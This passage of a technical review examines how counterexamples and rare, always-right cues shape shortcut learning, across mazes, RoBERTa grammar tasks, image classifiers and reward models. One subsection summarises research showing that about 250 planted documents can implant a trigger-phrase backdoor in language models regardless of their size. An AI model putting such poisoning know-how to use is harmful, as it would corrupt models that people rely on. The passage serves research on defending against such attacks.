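Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a result that explains why small doses can fail. If the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that follows the shortcut loses at most 1 in each counterexample level. Its average loss is therefore at most 1 − p. Real training stops a little short of the best possible average reward, by some amount ε. If

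$$1-p\le\varepsilon,$$

the shortcut may be good enough for training to stop there. The theorem allows for this outcome but does not predict it, because it says nothing about which of the good-enough policies an agent will learn.

Longer training should make ε smaller, so agents should need fewer counterexamples. This happened to some extent in the dish maze. With 0.1% counterexamples, agents gradually stopped following the shortcut as training continued past 200 million steps. With fewer counterexamples, even 1.5 billion steps made little difference.

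The researchers also varied how prominent the dish was. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, one of which marks the position of the cheese. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish. With only one such grid, agents were fairly robust even with very few counterexamples, and adding copies made them much more likely to follow the dish. The copies change neither p nor the rules of the game, so how many counterexamples an agent needs also depends on how easily it can extract the shortcut.

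### Twenty ambiguous language tasks

The smallest proportions of counterexamples found to change what a model learns come from experiments on language models. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), 20 tasks in which a model sorts sentences into two classes. Each task pairs one of four grammatical features, which the model is meant to learn, with one of five surface features, which serve as shortcuts. In one task, for example, every sentence in the first class has a main verb ending in "ing" and contains the word "the", while no sentence in the second class has either.

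The researchers tested versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They pretrained 12 models on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and added the public version, RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on every task. The training sets had about 10,000 sentences, and in some runs the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of them (about 10, 30 or 100 sentences) with counterexamples, which made p 0.999, 0.997 or 0.99.

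All the test sentences were counterexamples, built from different templates so that a model couldn't succeed by recognising familiar sentence patterns. The score runs from −1 for a model that always follows the surface feature to 1 for a model that always follows the grammatical one.

With no counterexamples in the training data, only RoBERTa-base showed any regular preference for grammar, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time. The other models mostly followed the surface feature. Models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples to switch from the surface feature to grammar.

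| Words of pretraining | Dose at which most runs switch to grammar | Implied extra cost of the grammatical rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Not complete at 1% | More than 810 bits |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 290 to 810 bits |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 110 to 290 bits |
| 30 billion | Already mixed at 0% | Close to 0 bits |

The last column applies the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, in which a learner adopts the intended rule once the rule saves more bits than are needed to describe it. In a set of 10,000 sentences, a clean grammatical rule saves about 110 bits at p = 0.999, 290 at 0.997 and 810 at 0.99. These figures interpret the results using that theory and do not test it. They suggest that pretraining shortens the description of the grammatical rule relative to that of the surface rule, until the two are about the same length.

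Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on single features, with no competing cue. Most models did almost perfectly, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words struggled with two of the grammatical features. The researchers left out results for any feature that a model had failed to learn in isolation. So a model could learn a grammatical feature well and still rely on the surface one, and models needed far more pretraining text to rely on the grammatical feature than to learn it.

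Results also varied widely between pairs of features. Most models ignored sentence length in favour of grammar even without counterexamples. Capitalisation was the strongest shortcut, followed by the presence of "the" and word order. RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually ignored "the" at p = 1, where the word's presence predicted every label. In a task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with title-case capitalisation, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples to learn the grammatical rule, and the models trained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100. The models trained on 1 million words never learned it, though they eventually abandoned the capitalisation rule.

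Later work has mostly returned to the case of full correlation. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on limited text, used MSGS as a hidden test (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) puts ambiguous examples in the prompt of a large language model instead of fine-tuning it. The models had strong biases from pretraining about which task the examples represented, but an explicit instruction could change these biases, especially in models already trained to follow instructions.

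*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* again varies the share of counterexamples, using GPT-2, a model from 2019. The model earned rewards for continuing a film review in a positive tone if the prompt contained the intended feature, and in a negative tone if it did not. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating. The counterexamples contained the shortcut without the intended feature. When the intended feature was very easy to extract, the model did well on such prompts without any counterexamples in training. As the feature became harder to extract compared with the shortcut, the share of counterexamples the model needed rose to 1%, then 5%, then 50%.

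Even with these counterexamples, the model did poorly in most of the harder tasks on prompts that contained the intended feature without the shortcut. Such prompts never appeared in training, and the model may have learned only that the shortcut by itself does not call for a positive tone. The MSGS counterexamples covered both kinds of conflict, which may be one reason why so few were enough.

### Why a tiny dose is sometimes enough

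Image benchmarks usually contain a much larger share of counterexamples, but models trained in the ordinary way still rely on the shortcut. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) selected photographs from CelebA to make age and gender increasingly correlated. Accuracy on the counterexamples fell as the correlation rose, although counterexamples still made up 11% of the photographs at the strongest setting.

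Part of this contrast comes from how researchers define success. In the Waterbirds experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, p was about 0.95 and worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, which counts as a poor result for that benchmark. The same accuracy on a test containing only counterexamples, with equally common classes, would give an MSGS score of about 0.48, which Warstadt and colleagues would describe as leaning towards the intended feature. The gap between language and images is therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, but the proportions of counterexamples in the training data still differ enormously.

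| Task | p | Counterexamples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSGS, RoBERTa-base, irregular verbs and capitalisation | 0.999 | 10 sentences | Intended feature |
| Cheese in the corner | 0.99 | About 15,600 levels | Shortcut |
| CoinRun | About 0.98 | About 2,000 levels | Far fewer failures |
| Waterbirds | 0.95 | 240 images | Intended feature, with many errors |

A minimum number of counterexamples that holds across tasks cannot explain these results. The corner maze used new levels throughout training, about 1.56 million in all, so a 1% share of counterexamples came to about 15,600 levels. That was not enough, while 10 sentences were enough for RoBERTa-base. The number may still matter within a single task, but none of these experiments can show whether it does, because the number and share of counterexamples rise together in a training set of fixed size.

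The MSGS models went through the training set only five times, so repetition can't be the main reason that 10 counterexample sentences were enough. Repetition can help in other settings, as the longer runs in the dish maze showed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that replay the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In the corner maze, these methods raised the share of counterexamples in training and succeeded even when the original share was 1%. But repeating a small, fixed set can also lead a network to memorise it, as the linear model of Puli and colleagues did with its roughly 100 counterexamples. Short fine-tuning may have protected the MSGS models from this, but that is only a conjecture.

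The MSGS results are good evidence that language models with more pretraining need fewer counterexamples, though the researchers also used smaller networks for the smaller amounts of text, so size may account for some of the effect. *Think Twice* (2023) found that models that answer questions about a text relied less on shortcuts when they had more pretraining data and more parameters, with some exceptions. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that pretraining a model to fill in missing words makes it less likely to get stuck on a shortcut. In the paper's toy example, a linear network stalled for many steps at the accuracy that the shortcut alone would give, even though a perfect solution existed. Pretraining isn't essential, since the CoinRun agents learned from scratch and needed only 2% counterexamples. It also doesn't guarantee success, since image networks that score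 poorly on Waterbirds are usually pretrained.

The ease of the two features is the explanation with the broadest support. With the same model and the same amount of pretraining, the dose of counterexamples changed with the pair of features in MSGS, and it ranged from zero to 50% in the GPT-2 tasks. In the dish maze, copying the shortcut into more grids was enough to raise the dose. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) found a matching effect in image networks, where a weaker shortcut caused similar failures only if counterexamples were much rarer.

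Ease of extraction may therefore explain much of the difference between MSGS and image benchmarks. A model with enough pretraining can identify the MSGS grammatical features almost perfectly, so a few counterexamples only have to change which feature it uses. In Waterbirds, the network may also have to get better at recognising the birds. This explanation is a conjecture, because nobody in these studies used a common scale to measure how easily models extract the relevant features of sentences, maze objects and birds.

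## Cues that are rare but always right

A few counterexamples can stop a model from relying on a shortcut. A model can also learn a shortcut from very few training examples if the cue always appears with the same label. The cue's reliability is then 1, but its prevalence is so low that p stays close to 0.5.

### Why p misses a rare cue

Suppose a training set has 60,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and ten of the cow photographs have a red stamp. A model that answers "cow" when it sees the stamp and guesses at random on the rest is right on about 30,005 photographs, so p = 0.50008. The correlation coefficient between stamp and label is 0.013. The stamp is almost useless by either measure, even though every photograph with the stamp shows a cow.

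Laplace's rule of succession estimates reliability cautiously from a few cases by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If k photographs have the stamp and all of them show cows, the estimate is (k + 1)/(k + 2), or log-odds of ln(k + 1).

| Stamped photographs, all of cows | Prevalence | p | Estimated reliability | Log-odds of a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.005% | 0.50003 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
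| 10 | 0.017% | 0.50008 | 0.92 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 0.17% | 0.5008 | 0.99 | 4.62 |
| 5,000 | 8.3% | 0.542 | 0.9998 | 8.52 |

The size of the training set does not affect the last two columns. Ten stamps in 600,000 photographs are as informative as ten in 60,000, although the correlation coefficient falls from 0.013 to 0.004.

Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, describe the same problem in statistical tests of whether two variables are related. In one simulation they kept 100 rare cases and raised the total sample from 200 to 2,000. The correlation shrank, and the test's chance of detecting the real link levelled off well below 1. They prove that the precision of such tests depends on the number of rare cases rather than the total. Their rare event is an outcome, not an input feature, but a correlation coefficient is the same whichever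 variable is the outcome.

A few matches can also be a coincidence. If the stamp had nothing to do with the label, all ten would fall on cows about once in 1,000 cases, and a photograph has many more than 1,000 details that could serve as a cue. A detail that occurs in only one photograph necessarily matches the label every time it appears, so its perfect record is no evidence that it predicts the label.

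If the animal is clearly visible, a model can fit the training data without giving the stamp any weight, but no training example counts against using it. The same is true of any shortcut that appears alongside a clean intended feature.

### How few images are enough

*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022) measured how many examples a network needs to learn a rare cue that always matches the label. The experiments used three ten-class image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Yang and Chaudhuri chose one class, such as the digit zero, and added a pattern to some of its training images. They marked from 1 to 5,000 of the 60,000 images for digits and clothing, and up to 500 of the 50,000 for photographs. The labels stayed correct, so a network could classify every marked image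 without using the pattern.

Three of the seven patterns were small marks of increasing size, three were random noise covering the whole image at increasing brightness, and the last, designed for MNIST, resembled the digit one.

After training, Yang and Chaudhuri added the pattern to test images of all classes. Their *spurious score* is the share of test images on which this raises the predicted probability of the marked class by more than 0.1. Such a rise may not change the predicted class, so the score can detect weaker effects than an error rate would.

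| Pattern | Network | Fewest marked images with an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest noise | MLP on digits and clothing, ResNet on photographs | 1 to 3 |
| Largest of the small marks | MLP | Fewer than 100 |
| Largest of the small marks | Simple convolutional network | Slightly more than the MLP |
| Largest of the small marks | ResNets and VGG-16 on photographs | No clear effect |

How easily a model can extract a pattern explains much of the difference between patterns. Patterns that changed an image's pixels more had higher spurious scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 in the three datasets. The brightest noise changed an MNIST image about 15 times as much as the smallest mark did.

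The differences between networks are harder to interpret. In Yang and Chaudhuri's experiments, MLPs learned the small marks most easily, yet they stayed about 90% confident in the right digit when half of its visible pixels were removed, while convolutional networks lost more confidence. These results conflict with the researchers' suggestion that networks more sensitive to their input learn small marks more easily. Another complication is that the ResNets and VGG-16 trained on photographs that the researchers randomly shifted and flipped, which moved the marks around. Network size made little difference within each type.

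The effect also appeared with more natural cues, such as grass or dim light in a photograph. Ten examples, less than 0.02% of the training set, significantly changed the network's predictions in five of nine trials.

### A sharp rise near zero

To explain why so few examples can be enough, Yang and Chaudhuri analysed a linear model with two classes. If the pattern is rare and there is no penalty on large weights, their equations imply that adding the pattern changes the model's output by approximately

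$$u\,\frac{\pi R}{1+\pi R}.$$

Here π is the pattern's prevalence and u is the share of the label's variation that the intended feature doesn't explain. R measures how much the pattern stands out, and equals the pattern's squared size divided by the variance of ordinary images in the same direction. If R is 10,000, the effect reaches half of its maximum at a prevalence of 0.01%, which is six images in 60,000. Going from no marked images to six therefore increases the effect as much as going from six to thousands.

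If the intended feature is perfectly clean, u is zero and the best linear fit gives the pattern no weight. The MNIST networks learned the pattern even though they classified about 98% of ordinary test digits correctly. They may have put weight on it early in training, before they could recognise the digits well, and the training data contained no counterexamples that would have reduced that weight later.

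### Privacy, accuracy and deletion

Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, studied the extreme case, a cue that appears in only one training image. They put a 5 × 5 pixel letter near the corner of one image, then compared the network's response to that letter with its response to random patches. They repeated this with 100 MNIST images. In the five cases with the largest effect, the letter raised the average probability of the marked image's label by four to six percentage points more than a random patch did. Some of the other cases showed no effect, and results varied with the random seed. Dropout, data augmentation and batch normalisation, which often reduce overfitting, did not prevent the networks from learning the letter.

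Hartley and Tsaftaris are concerned that hospitals may miss a patient's name when they remove names from X-rays that will be used as training data. A network could then associate the name with that patient's diagnosis and misdiagnose someone else with the same name.

Rare cues can also reveal whose data a network was trained on. Yang and Chaudhuri tested this with a membership inference attack, in which an attacker uses a network's outputs to guess whether an image was in its training set. The attack was generally more accurate on marked images when there were only a few of them. They also recount an earlier case in which one training photograph showed Tony Blair against a pink background, and the classifier then gave any picture with a pink background a higher probability of being "Tony Blair".

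Ordinary accuracy tests do not detect the problem. Accuracy on unmarked MNIST test images stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the patterns and numbers of marked training images. Yang and Chaudhuri then added the pattern to test images from the other classes. Some patterns lowered accuracy even in networks that had never seen them, but accuracy fell further once about 10 to 100 training images (roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set) had the pattern.

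Yang and Chaudhuri then deleted the marked images and continued training for as long as the original training had lasted, but the spurious score hardly changed. This is likely because deletion removes the evidence for the cue without adding any evidence against it. A marked image from another class would reduce the network's weight on the pattern, but an unmarked image may have little effect on that weight.

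### The same number in a larger training set

These image experiments varied the number of marked images in training sets of fixed size, so the number of marked images and their share of the data rose together. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a language model's training data. The planted documents linked a trigger phrase to an unwanted behaviour, so the phrase was a rare cue with a reliability of 1.

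The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were pretrained on more text, from 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. At every size, 250 documents were enough to teach the behaviour, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. If learning the behaviour had depended on that percentage, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents.

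Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which might have offset the dilution, so Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The results were similar. When they fine-tuned existing models instead, a hundredfold increase in clean examples had little effect. The number of planted examples needed grew roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is close to constant in practice. More complex behaviours could require more than 250 planted examples.

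### When clean data strengthen the cue

More clean data can make a rare cue more influential. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7. The training set also had 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7.

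They then added 9,000 correctly labeled, unpatched images of the digits 0 to 4. The share of patched images in the training set fell from 20% to about 4%, but the error rate on patched test images rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead reduced the error rate to 6.2%.

In the original training set, two rules fitted the 500 images equally well: "a patch means 7" and "the digits 0 to 4 mean 7". The unpatched images of 0 to 4 contradicted the rule about digits, so the patch was the better explanation.

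A language model showed a similar effect when Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples that linked a name to a harmless habit, answering in German. The name never triggered the habit when the model was trained on those examples alone, but it did in 72% of responses when 100,000 closely matched clean examples were added. With that much clean data, the model still needed about 500 examples linking the name to German to learn the habit. The same share of such examples could produce a strong effect in a large training set and none in a small one.

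Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model in which the strength of the effect, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$\frac{1}{1+c/n_m+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

Here n_m and n_c are the numbers of marked and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the marked ones. The constants c and a are how strongly training is biased against attributing the behaviour to the cue and to the task, respectively. With illustrative values of c = 1,500, a = 50 and q = 1, the effect is 0.03 for 5,000 marked examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76, but with the same clean examples and only 100 marked ones, it would be 0.06. The effect weakened again when marked examples were so rare that the average training batch contained fewer than one, a limit on dilution that the formula leaves out.

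### When share matters

Share may be the better measure when no cue distinguishes the unusual examples from the rest. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the text used to pretrain language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, was approximately

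$$C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where C and the exponent a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

Each corrupted run used as much text as the clean run it was compared with, so this experiment does not separate the effect of the share of corrupted text from the effect of its amount either. The argument for share is that the training objective is an average, which weights corrupted text by ε and clean text by 1 − ε. If no cue distinguishes the two, the model has to fit both with the same predictions, so adding clean text should reduce the damage.

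The linear formula from Yang and Chaudhuri also depends on share, because ordinary images in that model vary slightly in the direction of the pattern, so every extra clean image contains a little evidence about it. In Clarke and colleagues' formula, the resistance is fixed, and a certain number of marked examples can overcome it. Together, the formulas suggest that number matters most when a cue is unlike anything else in the data, as a trigger phrase is, and that share matters more when ordinary examples resemble the cue or contradict it. None of these experiments tests this directly.

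### What "weak" should mean

Two cues with the same p can differ greatly in how much they reveal about an example. Suppose that 1,200 of the 60,000 photographs have a stamp and all of them show cows, while the background appears in every photograph and matches the label 51% of the time. Both cues have p = 0.51. By Laplace's rule, the stamp adds 7.1 to the log-odds of a cow, but the background adds only 0.04. The word "weak" is best kept for cues with low reliability, like the background, rather than rare cues like the stamp.

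For common cues such as backgrounds, reliability is usually the right measure of dose, because it sets the weight that a calibrated model gives the cue. But a cue that is always right has the same reliability whether it appears in 3 training images or 5,000, so the number of examples is more informative. The share of images that contain the cue is a better measure of its effect on average accuracy, since a cue in 0.02% of the test images can cause errors on at most 0.02% of them.

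Cues that are rare and only mostly right have been studied less. By Laplace's rule, one counterexample among ten stamped photographs would lower the log-odds from 2.40 to 1.61, and one among 100 would lower them from 4.62 to 3.91. The experiments with marked images and trigger phrases used only cues that were always right, so they do not show whether a single counterexample would weaken a network's reliance on a rare cue by a similar amount.

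## Language models fine-tuned at controlled strengths

Language models can also learn shortcuts that appear in most of their training prompts, such as a user's opinion about the answer. Matton and colleagues set the strength of two such shortcuts and measured the effect on six open models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters.

### Grading mathematics and sorting biographies

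In the first task, the models judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. The training set had 1,750 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The shortcut was the user's opinion at the end of every prompt, which said that the user thought the solution was correct, thought it was incorrect, or was unsure.

In the second task, the models classified people as attorneys or paralegals from their biographies, and the shortcut was gender. The training set had 1,000 biographies for each occupation. The original dataset had 173 male paralegals and 973 female ones, which was too few men to reach every correlation strength, so the researchers used Claude Opus to change the gender in some of the texts. They also had it rephrase the words "attorney", "lawyer" and "paralegal", because those words would have made the task trivial.

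Matton and colleagues fine-tuned the models at p = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95 and gave each one a reversed test. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct solution higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5 and a completely backwards ranking gives 0. When the training loss covered only the answer, average AUROC in mathematics fell from 0.783 at p = 0.5 to 0.585 at 0.75 and 0.077 at 0.95. For occupations, it fell from 0.950 to 0.837 and then to 0.378.

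The mathematics shortcut was an opinion with three possible values rather than two: "correct", "incorrect" and "unsure". At p = 0.95, 95% of incorrect solutions came with "incorrect" and 2.5% with each of the other two opinions. Among correct solutions, 5% came with "incorrect" and 47.5% with each of the others. In this training data, "I'm unsure" was therefore as strong a sign of a correct solution as "I think this solution is correct", even though it sounds neutral.

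The models already followed users' opinions before fine-tuning. On the reversed mathematics test for p = 0.95, the original models had an AUROC of 0.113 and the fine-tuned models had 0.077, which is weak evidence that fine-tuning taught them the shortcut. Fine-tuning on balanced data had a clearer effect. Models trained this way, with the loss computed only on the answer, scored about 0.79 on the matched, balanced and reversed tests, so 3,500 examples were enough to remove nearly all of their reliance on the opinion. In the occupation task, the original models scored 0.762 on the reversed test and 0.814 on the matched one, so they relied on gender only slightly, and most of the reliance at p = 0.95 came from fine-tuning.

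### How much of the fall the data justify

AUROC fell sooner in mathematics because the models found the solutions harder to judge than the biographies. Under the log-odds rule, a shortcut of a given strength adds the same amount in both tasks, so it more easily outweighs the weaker evidence in mathematics.

We can estimate how far AUROC would fall for an ideal learner. Take one test example from each class, and let q be the share of test examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. The shortcut helps to rank the pair correctly if it agrees with the label on both examples, which has probability q². It works against the correct ranking if it disagrees on both, which has probability (1 − q)². Otherwise both examples have the same shortcut value, or equivalent ones, and the shortcut makes no difference. If the log-odds from the content follow a normal distribution with the same spread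 in each class, the expected AUROC is

$$q^2\,\Phi(a+b)+(1-q)^2\,\Phi(a-b)+2q(1-q)\,\Phi(a),\qquad b=\frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ(a) is the AUROC from the content alone, taken from the models trained at p = 0.5. The table gives the models' scores on the reversed tests, with the estimates for an ideal learner in brackets.

| Task | Training loss covers | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 |
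|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Answer only | 0.783 | 0.585 (0.51) | 0.077 (0.08) |
| Mathematics | Whole text | 0.706 | 0.380 (0.37) | 0.062 (0.07) |
| Occupations | Answer only | 0.950 | 0.837 (0.89) | 0.378 (0.49) |
| Occupations | Whole text | 0.949 | 0.878 (0.89) | 0.271 (0.48) |

These estimates suggest that the training data justify most of the fall. But the close match in mathematics at p = 0.95 is not strong evidence, because any model that followed the opinion almost completely would score about 0.08. In the occupation task at p = 0.95, the models scored well below the estimate, so they probably gave gender more weight than the data justify. Matton and colleagues trained each model only once per setting, so small differences may be noise.

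Part of the fall also comes from the tests, which get harder as p rises because the shortcut agrees with the label on 25% of the reversed test examples at p = 0.75 but on only 5% at p = 0.95. Balanced tests avoid this problem. When the loss was computed only on the answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.95 lowered balanced-test AUROC from 0.783 to 0.583 in mathematics and from 0.950 to 0.793 for occupations. The formula gives 0.64 and 0.84 for an ideal learner, so the models did somewhat worse than an ideal learner would in both tasks, but the decline was much smaller than on the reversed tests.

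### Averaging over edited copies

Matton and colleagues also developed *counterfactual test-time augmentation*, a repair that works after training without labeled data or changes to the model's weights. An editing program makes a copy of the input for each value of the shortcut, and the model scores every copy. The repaired prediction is a weighted average of these scores.

Suppose a model trained at p = 0.95 has learned to associate women with paralegals, and the rest of a biography makes "paralegal" 75% likely. By the log-odds rule, the model gives "paralegal" a probability of 98% if the biography is about a woman and 14% if it is about a man. The equally weighted average is 56%, which is too low but still ranks biographies correctly, because stronger evidence for "paralegal" in the rest of the text raises both probabilities.

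For the probability to be right as well, the weights have to match each gender's share of the training biographies with similar text. Among training biographies with this much evidence for "paralegal", 72.5% are about women (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05). Weighting the two scores by 72.5% and 27.5% gives the correct probability, 75%.

A user without the training data can't calculate these weights directly, so Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability the language model assigns to each copy's text. The estimate assumes that the model's text probabilities match the training distribution and that the editing doesn't change a copy's probability for unrelated reasons, such as awkward phrasing. The first assumption is more plausible if the training loss covered the whole text.

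To choose between estimated and equal weights, they run three tests on unlabelled inputs. They use the estimated weights only if

- changing the shortcut shifts the model's log-odds by at least 0.5 on average;
- no version of the shortcut typically gets more than 80% of the weight; and
- the weight on the version that favours a label rises with the other evidence for that label, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5.

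The table gives AUROC on the reversed tests at p = 0.95 and compares the repair with fine-tuning on balanced data.

| Task | Training loss covers | Without repair | With repair | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Answer only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Mathematics | Whole text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Occupations | Answer only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Occupations | Whole text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |

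The repair looks better when measured by AUROC than by accuracy. In mathematics, with the loss computed only on the answer, the repair raised accuracy from 6% to 52%, barely better than guessing, while balanced training reached 72%. The repair also makes the models perform worse if the shortcut still holds in use. On the matched test, it lowered the same models' AUROC from 0.964 to 0.676.

The repair beat balanced training in only one case, possibly because the weights of a model trained at p = 0.95 contain a second, indirect prediction of the label. Matton and colleagues suggest that such a model assigns a higher probability to a text when the text's shortcut fits its content.

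Averaging with equal weights removes the shortcut's effect on the ranking, so the resulting AUROC also estimates how much the models had learned about the intended feature. In mathematics with the loss on the answer only, it was 0.796 at p = 0.75 and 0.676 at p = 0.95, which fits the earlier result that a strong shortcut slows learning of the intended feature. For occupations it was 0.945 at p = 0.95, almost the same as at p = 0.5. Those models had learned to tell the occupations apart but still gave gender too much weight.

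A simpler fix for mathematics is to replace every opinion with "I'm unsure". This ranked solutions about as well as averaging did, but the models' confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 0.45, compared with 0.16 for averaging, probably because "unsure" was correlated with correct solutions in the training data.

The method works only if the user knows the shortcut and all its possible values, and if the editor can change the shortcut without changing anything else. Replacing a sentence of opinion is easy, but editing the biographies required one language model to change the text and another to check the result.

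### An earlier test with rewards

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* measured how easily GPT-2 could extract each feature by the number of bits the model needed to learn it.

| Intended feature | Shortcut | Bits for intended feature | Bits for shortcut | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 174 | 113 | 1% |
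| High rating | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | A dash at the start | 907 | 171 | 50% |

A model can do well on the counterexamples without learning the intended feature, as probably happened in the last task. With 50% counterexamples, only a quarter of the training prompts contained the intended feature, so a model that always wrote a negative continuation would be right on 75% of them. Reward fell sharply on prompts with both features, and the researchers suggest the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. So the 50% figure is not evidence that the model eventually learned to count spaces.

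A small transformer trained on strings of digits showed a similar pattern. It earned rewards for writing an increasing sequence if the prompt had the intended feature and a decreasing one if it did not. The shortcut was the digit 2. With 10% counterexamples, the model earned a reward above 0.9 out of 1 when the intended feature was the digit 1, which was as easy to extract as the shortcut. The same share of counterexamples was not enough when the intended feature was that the first and last digits matched, which took more than three times as many bits to extract.

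### When the answer is usually C

The position of the correct answer can also be a shortcut. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on four-option multiple-choice questions, arranged so that option C was correct about 75% of the time. In the test set, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four options.

Accuracy fell only slightly, but the share of wrong answers that were C rose from about 30% to about 70%. We would expect this from the log-odds rule, because an ideal learner would add ln(0.75/0.083) = 2.2 to the log-odds of C against each other option, which matters only when the question itself leaves the answer in doubt. Average accuracy can therefore hide a strong preference for C. The researchers tested only one strength, so the experiment does not show how the preference grows with p.

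In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues added to each training question a passage that gave information about the correct answer without stating it. The resulting model got almost every test question right when the passage pointed to the correct answer. Its accuracy was 13% without a passage and close to zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without these passages scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

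Both experiments used a method in which the model gradually learns to replace written reasoning with internal activations that people can't read. Zhang and colleagues argue that this method encourages shortcuts. In the second experiment, the model gave the wrong answer suggested by the passage 20% of the time after the first pass through the data, which used written reasoning, and nearly 100% of the time from the second pass onwards. But the model had also trained more on the shortcut by then, so the change of reasoning method may not be the cause.

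### Varying the share of affected examples

Some experiments vary how many training examples contain a cue rather than how reliable the cue is. One group of researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, with two methods that use judgments of quality. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses, one preferred over the other, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single responses marked as good or bad. They trained 162 checkpoints (saved versions of models) on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents, with a cue in either 10% or 90% of the data.

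The results were mixed, and some models did better at 90% than at 10%. This does not contradict the fall that Matton and colleagues found, because the design mainly varies prevalence, whereas how much a calibrated model relies on a common cue depends on the cue's reliability.

### Length in preference data

Developers also train language models on people's preferences. They usually train a *reward model* to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Length is a well-known shortcut for predicting these preferences. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) report in *Patterning in Practice* that the preferred response is the longer one in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. If we treat this share as p, being longer adds only 0.24 to 0.53 to the log-odds that a response is preferred.

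Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on one such dataset, starting from a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They tested it on pairs of correct and incorrect responses in several styles. The model chose the correct response in 70.6% of pairs when the styles matched. This rose to 87.6% when the correct response was longer or more heavily formatted, and fell to 42.4% when the incorrect response was.

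Most of this 45-point gap would also appear in an ideal learner, even though the shortcut was weak, because the model's evidence about quality was weak too. Under the same normal assumption as before, an ideal learner that was right 70.6% of the time without style cues, and that gave style a log-odds weight of 0.53, would score about 85% and 52%. The reward model still seems to have relied on style more than the typical strength of the length cue would justify. This comparison is rough because the responses differed in formatting as well as length, and p may differ in the dataset that Wang and colleagues used.

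To reduce the bias, they estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's loss on the different kinds of test pair. They then reweighted the data using these estimates and retrained the model. Accuracy rose to 56.6% when style favoured the incorrect response and fell to 73.6% when it favoured the correct one, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Weights calculated for this model also reduced the bias in versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters.

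People sometimes want a longer answer, so length is not purely a shortcut. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that balancing length in the training data lowers a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubles its failures on prompts where people prefer the longer response.

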